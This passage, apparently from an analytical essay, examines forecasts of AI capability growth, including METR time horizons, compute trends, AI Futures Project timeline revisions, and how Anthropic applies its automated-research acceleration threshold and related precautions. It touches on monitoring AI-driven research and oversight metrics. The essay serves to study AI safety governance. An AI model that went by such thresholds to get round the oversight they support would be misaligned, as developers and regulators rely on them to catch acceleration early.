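months, or simply nT if g is 1. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon is nine doublings away. With T at four months, a steady exponential takes 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the total is 54 months. If each takes 10% less, it is about 25 months, and after 40 months the horizon is infinite.

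One of the main researchers behind METR's original study argued in January 2026 that an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which it started to fail. Growth in the horizon should therefore eventually become faster than exponential. But there is little data on when that starts or how quickly growth then accelerates. He pointed out that in the AI Futures Model, changing only the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. One of the modellers replied that a plain exponential gives 2035 with his own settings, and that making each doubling harder can delay the date without limit.

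Two forecasters can therefore accept all of METR's measurements and still disagree by decades. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They say the same of their uncertainty about which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether any finite horizon would be enough.

They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 5 after the extra 0.5 doubles three times. This avoids the question of what a one-year horizon means, but it needs reliable figures for uplift, and much of the evidence is what staff say about their own productivity.

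### Whether computing power can keep growing

Horizons have grown partly because developers have kept increasing the computing power and data that go into their models, and they can't do so at the same rate forever. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on compute.

While reinforcement learning uses a small part of a company's compute, the company can expand it much faster than its total compute. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 5% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. After that, it can grow only slightly faster than the total.

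Slower growth in compute could greatly slow the growth of horizons. Suppose ten times as much compute always brings three doublings of the horizon. If compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon doubles every four months. If growth falls to fourfold a year, the doubling time becomes 6.6 months, and the nine doublings needed to reach a one-year horizon take five years instead of three. If companies eventually buy most of the available chips, so that their compute can grow only as hardware improves, at perhaps 1.5 times a year, each doubling takes almost two years.

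This argument's weak point is its assumption that the relation between compute and horizons is fixed. Better training methods can raise horizons without more compute, and AI may now be speeding up the search for them. Infobae reports that METR tentatively found no serious limit at Anthropic over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or compute.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow. Their main disagreement with those who predict a general slowdown is over how much automated research will make up for it. A trend fitted to past horizons can't settle this disagreement, because AI contributed little to research for most of the period the trend covers.

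### What a horizon of several months would mean

Ho and colleagues extended their index in a straight line to October 2028, when it would reach about 4.4 units. They converted that value to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that the extrapolation does not account for whatever drives the trend.

The 17 weeks in the forecast seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours rather than working weeks of 40 hours. The formula turns 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks, and 11 is closer to 17. A reader who assumes working weeks will underestimate the forecast by a factor of four, or two doublings.

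It is also unclear what a model with such a horizon could do. METR's older tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. The METR author wrote that there was no right answer, because none of the tasks involved a model going back and forth with a person.

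Horizons also depend more on the type of task than some forecasters expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On that estimate, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a 240-hour horizon on the easily checked ones, almost a month and a half of work, so whether it has reached a one-month horizon depends on the tasks.

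*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has units that stay the same size along the scale, as degrees Celsius do. Nguyen and Fithian could find the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes because METR had many tasks of that length. There may be another easy stretch, or an unusually hard one, among tasks that take between a week and a year, and anyone who draws a straight line through that range assumes there is neither.

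The last premise, that some value corresponds to the event, can cause much larger errors than any of the doubling times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many respondents apparently expect a long delay between machines being able to do a job and the job being automated. Even a perfect forecast of horizons wouldn't predict the length of that delay.

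### Carrying the gap with real work forward

Most events people want to forecast involve real work, where agents do much worse than on tests. If the gap stays constant, it delays every date by the same amount. Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI is about five doublings, or 18 months if each doubling takes 110 days. Redwood Research had estimated a gap of only two or three times for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, which would delay each date by four to six months.

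If horizons also grow more slowly in real work, the delay gets longer the further ahead the forecast looks. The table below starts from Naam's estimates for OpenAI at 80% success: 9 hours on tests and 16 minutes in practice. The five-month doubling time is the rough figure for 50% success calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates.

| Target | Tests, doubling every 3.6 months | Real work, same rate | Real work, doubling every 5 months |
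|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 15 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| One year of work | 28 months | 46 months | 64 months |

If real work and the tests improve at equal rates, real work reaches both targets, a month of work and a year of work, 18 months after the tests do. If real work improves at the slower rate, it is 31 months behind at a month of work and 36 months behind at a year. Extrapolating the 19-month doubling time of OpenAI's 80% horizon would put a month of work almost 15 years away, but that rate is too uncertain to extend so far.

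Naam himself points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. So even if the gap is large, a forecast of rapid change might be off by only two or three years. Someone who expects no such change for decades would need evidence that growth in real work is much slower, and so far that evidence is limited.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with what had happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had grown relative to the prediction and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

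At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions would already have given 75% in February. They hadn't expected a score of 100%, because the scenario was faster than their median forecast when they published it.

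A critic objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of research, which drives the scenario's takeoff, was only 17% of the predicted value by the authors' own estimate. In November the same group concluded that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution to research may have jumped during 2026, or at least one of the two estimates may be badly wrong.

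Other forecasters underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 15 to 40 hours (her 20th to 80th percentile range). Seven weeks later she thought this was much too conservative. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year, and 29% that it would pass 32. Claude Mythos Preview probably passed 16 hours in April, and if the horizon doubled every 110 days, the longest would be above 80 hours by December. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about 2 times at Anthropic.

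The misses went in both directions, so no simple correction, such as moving every date closer, would fix them all. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted on most of the quantities its authors graded, while horizons grew faster than forecast. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated anyone is.

A forecast's success over a few months is also weak evidence for a date it predicts years away. The three curves from earlier all start with a doubling time of four months, and each later doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the same time, or 10% less. After six months, the slowing and accelerating curves are each within about 3% of the exponential, and METR's measurements are far too noisy to tell the three apart. After three years, the slowing curve is at about a fifth of the exponential, and the accelerating one is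 more than 7,000 times above it.

If the forecast held for six months, that would still be evidence against an immediate plateau, and it would suggest that the predicted rate is roughly right for the next few months. It wouldn't confirm that a one-year horizon will arrive on schedule, or that such a horizon would let a company do without its engineers.

### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before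 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They estimate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to what METR's figures give if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Several methods then lead to similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
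|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on METR's report, Anthropic's own figures or staff surveys. If the acceleration at Anthropic is smaller than METR thinks, several of the dates will be too early.

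The earliest date, February 2027, needs particular caution because it comes from the fast tail of the old forecast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the modelled chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had been less than 4%. The forecasters got the new date by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

How much we should trust those few runs depends on how often METR would report such a speed-up by mistake. Suppose the old 4% was a fair estimate, and METR would report the speed-up in 80% of cases where it was real. If METR would also report it in 10% of cases where it wasn't, the chance that it is real rises only to 25%. If METR would report it in just 1% of those cases, the chance rises to 77%. Outsiders can't judge which rate of false reports is closer to the truth, because Anthropic removed most of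 the relevant evidence.

Lifland and colleagues have good reason to doubt the old 4% too. They examined several ways their model might have been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and they warn that they wrote the analysis quickly and may have made errors. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's part would be only about 1.2, roughly what they assumed for May.

They also call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development because of what they expect in 2027. If companies or governments follow that advice, there will be no Superhuman AI Researcher by the forecast date, and nobody will be able to tell from its absence whether the forecast was right.

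## Relying on a trend in a safety decision

The AI Futures Project's call for a pause is an example of a *warning argument*, meaning an argument that a trend will reach a dangerous level by some date, so people should prepare now. People can use the same kind of data to make a *reassurance argument*, which is that the trend shows no break, so the models haven't crossed a danger threshold and work can carry on as before. Data too weak for the reassurance can still be good enough for the warning, because misplaced confidence can do more harm than needless caution.

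Suppose a precaution such as tighter security costs C, and a developer that goes without it loses L if its models have crossed the threshold. If p is the probability that they have, and the precaution would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking when

p × L > C

With invented values of 1 for C and 20 for L, the precaution is worthwhile whenever p is above 5%. If the data are so poor that analysts can say only that p is between 10% and 50%, the developer should still take the precaution, because that whole range is above 5%. A reassurance would require showing that p is below 5%, which data this vague can't do.

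Weak data don't justify every precaution, though. If C were 12 instead of 1, p would have to exceed 60%, and the same evidence would no longer be enough. Reversible precautions with a low C need the least evidence. People also disagree about the size of L. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises behind the most alarming forecasts remain hotly contested, and someone who thinks L is small will reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

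An unbroken trend is reassuring only to the extent that the test was likely to detect a break. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its pace of progress has doubled or stayed the same. Its test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real doubling 30% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a doubling falls only from 50% to 42%. If the test detected 95% of real doublings, the probability would fall to 5%. The company could truthfully report finding no break in the trend in either case.

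### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to manage risk as its models become more capable. Anthropic would meet the policy's threshold for automated research if it either had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or saw the pace of progress double, so that one year brought as much as "one would see in two years at baseline".

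Under the conditions described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling in its pace of progress. The company compares its pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, and with the progress it would expect now without that help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

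The policy distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. So even if Kwa's estimate that coding agents more than double a researcher's output is correct, that increase wouldn't meet the threshold, and neither would the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported.

By METR's figures, Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old rate, and about 80% of the increase was due to AI. There are several ways to apply the threshold to these figures. One is to count only AI's share of the increase, which is 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Another is to compare the actual pace with the pace without AI, which would have been 1.18 times the old rate. The actual pace was about 1.6 times that.

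| Pace relative to the old rate | With AI's contribution alone | Pace relative to the expected pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 (METR's overall judgment) | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 2.1 |

On every reading of the threshold, Anthropic is below 2 at the bottom of the interval and above 2 at the top. In between, whether it meets the threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. If only the total has to double, METR's estimate falls just short and its overall judgment just meets the threshold. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to double the pace, and about 2.7 for the pace to be double what was expected without AI.

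The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily show which assumption is right.

Cotra nevertheless read the threshold as already crossed. In her summary of the policy, overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation has to be a plausible reason for the speedup. METR's overall judgment of about 2 satisfies the first condition, and its 80% estimate easily satisfies the second. On this reading, AI's contribution alone doesn't have to reach 2.

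Cotra's reading of the requirement about causes is fair, since "a substantial part" of a doubling is less than all of it. Her case is weaker on the baseline, because METR compared the present pace with an average over an earlier period, while the policy uses the fastest extended period of progress. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 10% above its average, a ratio of 2 against the average would be about 1.8 against that stretch. Cotra's summary also leaves out the comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI, and METR's central figures fall short in that comparison. She took no part in METR's assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

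### From no doubling to an expected one

Anthropic's verdict changed within seven weeks. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate is compatible with a doubling, so it can't justify much confidence that none had happened.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, it told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic explained that it had based this decision on its expectations for later models and its general pace of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

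These statements are compatible because the system card covered one model, while the amendment concerned later ones. Anthropic first gave a reassurance about what it had observed, then a warning about what it expected. Under the wording "observe or expect", it can act on an observation or an expectation.

A company that relies on expectations can respond before benchmark scores confirm a faster trend. But outsiders can check an expectation only if they can see the forecast behind it. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration it expects. Anthropic also redacted the forecasts for future models that METR had seen.

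METR calls the threshold an "early warning threshold", and crossing it doesn't mean that a catastrophe is close. The measures Anthropic has planned for it include recording critical development work and using AI to watch for security threats from staff and AI systems. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable.

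Uncertain evidence can justify these precautions because they slow development fairly little. At 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year on its capability index, 14 days of progress is about one point. The actual loss is smaller, because other work continues during the wait. But if the danger is as close as the most worried forecasters think, two weeks may be too short to find a serious fault in a new model.

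### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any domain. In May, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the overly coarse response options, and the framing of the questions. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

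A small survey offers little reassurance. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job, and all of them say no. If 18% of the whole staff would say yes, a sample of 15 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. With a sample of 100, the chance would be about the same if 3% of the staff would say yes. Neither survey would help if employees were poor judges of whether a model could do their job.

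METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A model that can't replace any researcher might still make all of them much faster. METR's autumn findings strengthened this objection, because Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while AI was still mainly assisting people.

METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely for other reasons. By May, METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also shared a private supplement with some results from monitoring for signs of faster research.

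When many outsiders have used a model for months, a lack of public reports that it speeds up research is decent evidence that it doesn't. This lack can't be used as evidence about a model that only the developer's staff can use, because that model may be speeding up research long before the public hears of it.

The August risk report had a similar weakness. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete task-based evaluations were beginning to saturate. A flat score on a saturated test is not reassuring, because the test can no longer measure further improvement.

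Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Calling this "less than 2" is arithmetically correct, but the estimate was far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the acceleration was below 2.

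METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. That is a poor basis for reassurance, and when a threshold is meant as an early warning, a plausible crossing is a good reason to start preparing.

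### The cost of waiting for a sustained rise

Requiring an acceleration to be sustained protects a company from overreacting to one unusual model, but confirming that it is sustained takes time. Suppose a company's scores have been rising by 15 points a year and the rate suddenly doubles to 30. A new model comes out every two months, and its score is typically 2 points above or below the trend.

The first model after the change is on average 2.5 points above the old line, hardly more than the usual scatter. The second is 5 points above it and the third 7.5. An analyst who fits a line through the model released at the moment of the change and all the later ones would typically get the following results:

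| Months since the change | Points gained beyond the old trend | 95% interval for the new rate divided by the old |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 12 | 15 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

The change takes about six months to stand out from the scatter. By then the company has gained 7.5 extra points, or half a year's progress at the old rate. As a rule of thumb, five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so the company's models can complete tasks almost three times as long as planners had expected.

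After six months, the interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7, so the analyst knows only that progress is faster. A company that waits for the whole interval to be above 2 would wait forever in this example, because the true ratio is exactly 2. The real delay is also longer than the table shows, because analysts don't know when the change happened and the research behind a model is finished some time before its scores are available.

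Anthropic warned in its original prospectus of 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. According to Zinner, it added a week later that this had already happened.

Acting on the first high score risks a false alarm. In the invented example, even if the trend had not changed, a model would score at least 2.5 points above the line about one time in ten. With six models a year, a company that raised the alarm at every such score would have at least one false alarm in about half of all years.

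The jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how unstable an early estimate can be. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, gives two of Anthropic's calculations from that time. Moving the assumed break in the trend from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 changed the estimated increase in growth rate from 1.86 times (15.5 to 28.8 points a year) to 4.28 times (15.7 to 67.4). The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back near the earlier trend.

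A developer can limit both kinds of error with temporary precautions. It could tighten security after the first high score, keep the measures until two more models have come out, and drop them if both models are back on the old trend line. A false alarm would then lead to four months of extra security, and the developer would not have to wait six months to respond to a real acceleration.

### A planning trend that went out of date

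Safety teams also use trends to decide when defences have to be ready. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

Suppose a security team had planned to finish new defences by the time models could handle tasks eight times as long as today's. That takes three doublings, or 24 months at the original rate but 14 at the revised one. If the team kept to its original schedule, it would finish ten months late, and later still if the newest models marked a lasting shift to even faster growth.

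Tying the plan to a measured capability level instead of a date helps, but the team still needs a doubling time to decide when to start. If the defences take nine months to build, work has to begin when models reach 46% of the dangerous task length at the original rate, or 27% at the revised rate. Starting at 27% means spending some money early if progress is slower, but waiting until 46% means models will reach the dangerous level before the defences are ready if progress is faster. The team should recalculate the starting point after each major release.

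### Evidence to record in advance

A developer can make its later claims much easier to check by writing down in advance how it will judge them. For an acceleration threshold, it could specify the version of the index, which models count, the baseline period, and the size of change that will trigger each precaution. If it chooses these only after seeing the scores, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wide enough to support almost any conclusion.

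The dates of unreleased models belong in the same record. Brinsa notes that METR's assessment used the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A chart based on release dates places an internal model too late or leaves it out, even though the model may already be helping to build its successor.

Forecasts also matter because Anthropic has based its determination on them. Before training each model, the company could predict its score, with a range, and give the prediction to an outside evaluator. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code that would change if the text did. Once the company was willing to reveal the forecast, outsiders could use the hash to check that it was the original. A run of scores above the predicted range would be early evidence of acceleration, and a record of accurate forecasts would give people some reason to trust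 the next one.

Scores alone are little help in explaining why progress has sped up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics covering automation, the pace of progress, and how well people can oversee the work. The easier ones to track include researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Harder ones include trials that compare people working with and without AI, and retrospective checks of how often human reviewers missed AI mistakes.

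No single metric is enough, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Chan and colleagues also advise companies to measure automation separately for safety research and capabilities research, because safety work would fall further behind if only capabilities research sped up.

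Anthropic already publishes some data of this kind. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. The share of measured work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research in one week in July, which Anthropic calls a conservative estimate.

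The 26% is a useful early sign of automation, but it doesn't measure the pace of progress. As with OpenAI's success rates, a change in the mix of work could also raise it, so Anthropic needs to keep a fixed sample of tasks and rate it again each time. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, so human raters could score part of the sample without knowing its date.

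Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reason to limit who sees such evidence, but the company can still record it. Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive metrics only to auditors or key government officials, and governments could publish totals for the whole industry. Confidential reporting would meet only part of Cotra's call, quoted in Mother Jones, for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", because the public would still depend on the auditors' judgment.

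Precautions also need a record that outsiders can check. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, so nobody can verify the six-week delay. An evaluator who had received that date beforehand could have compared it with the compute logs once training began. The evaluator could also check the 14-day rule by sampling what staff used each new model for during its first two weeks, including work the company exempted as safety research.
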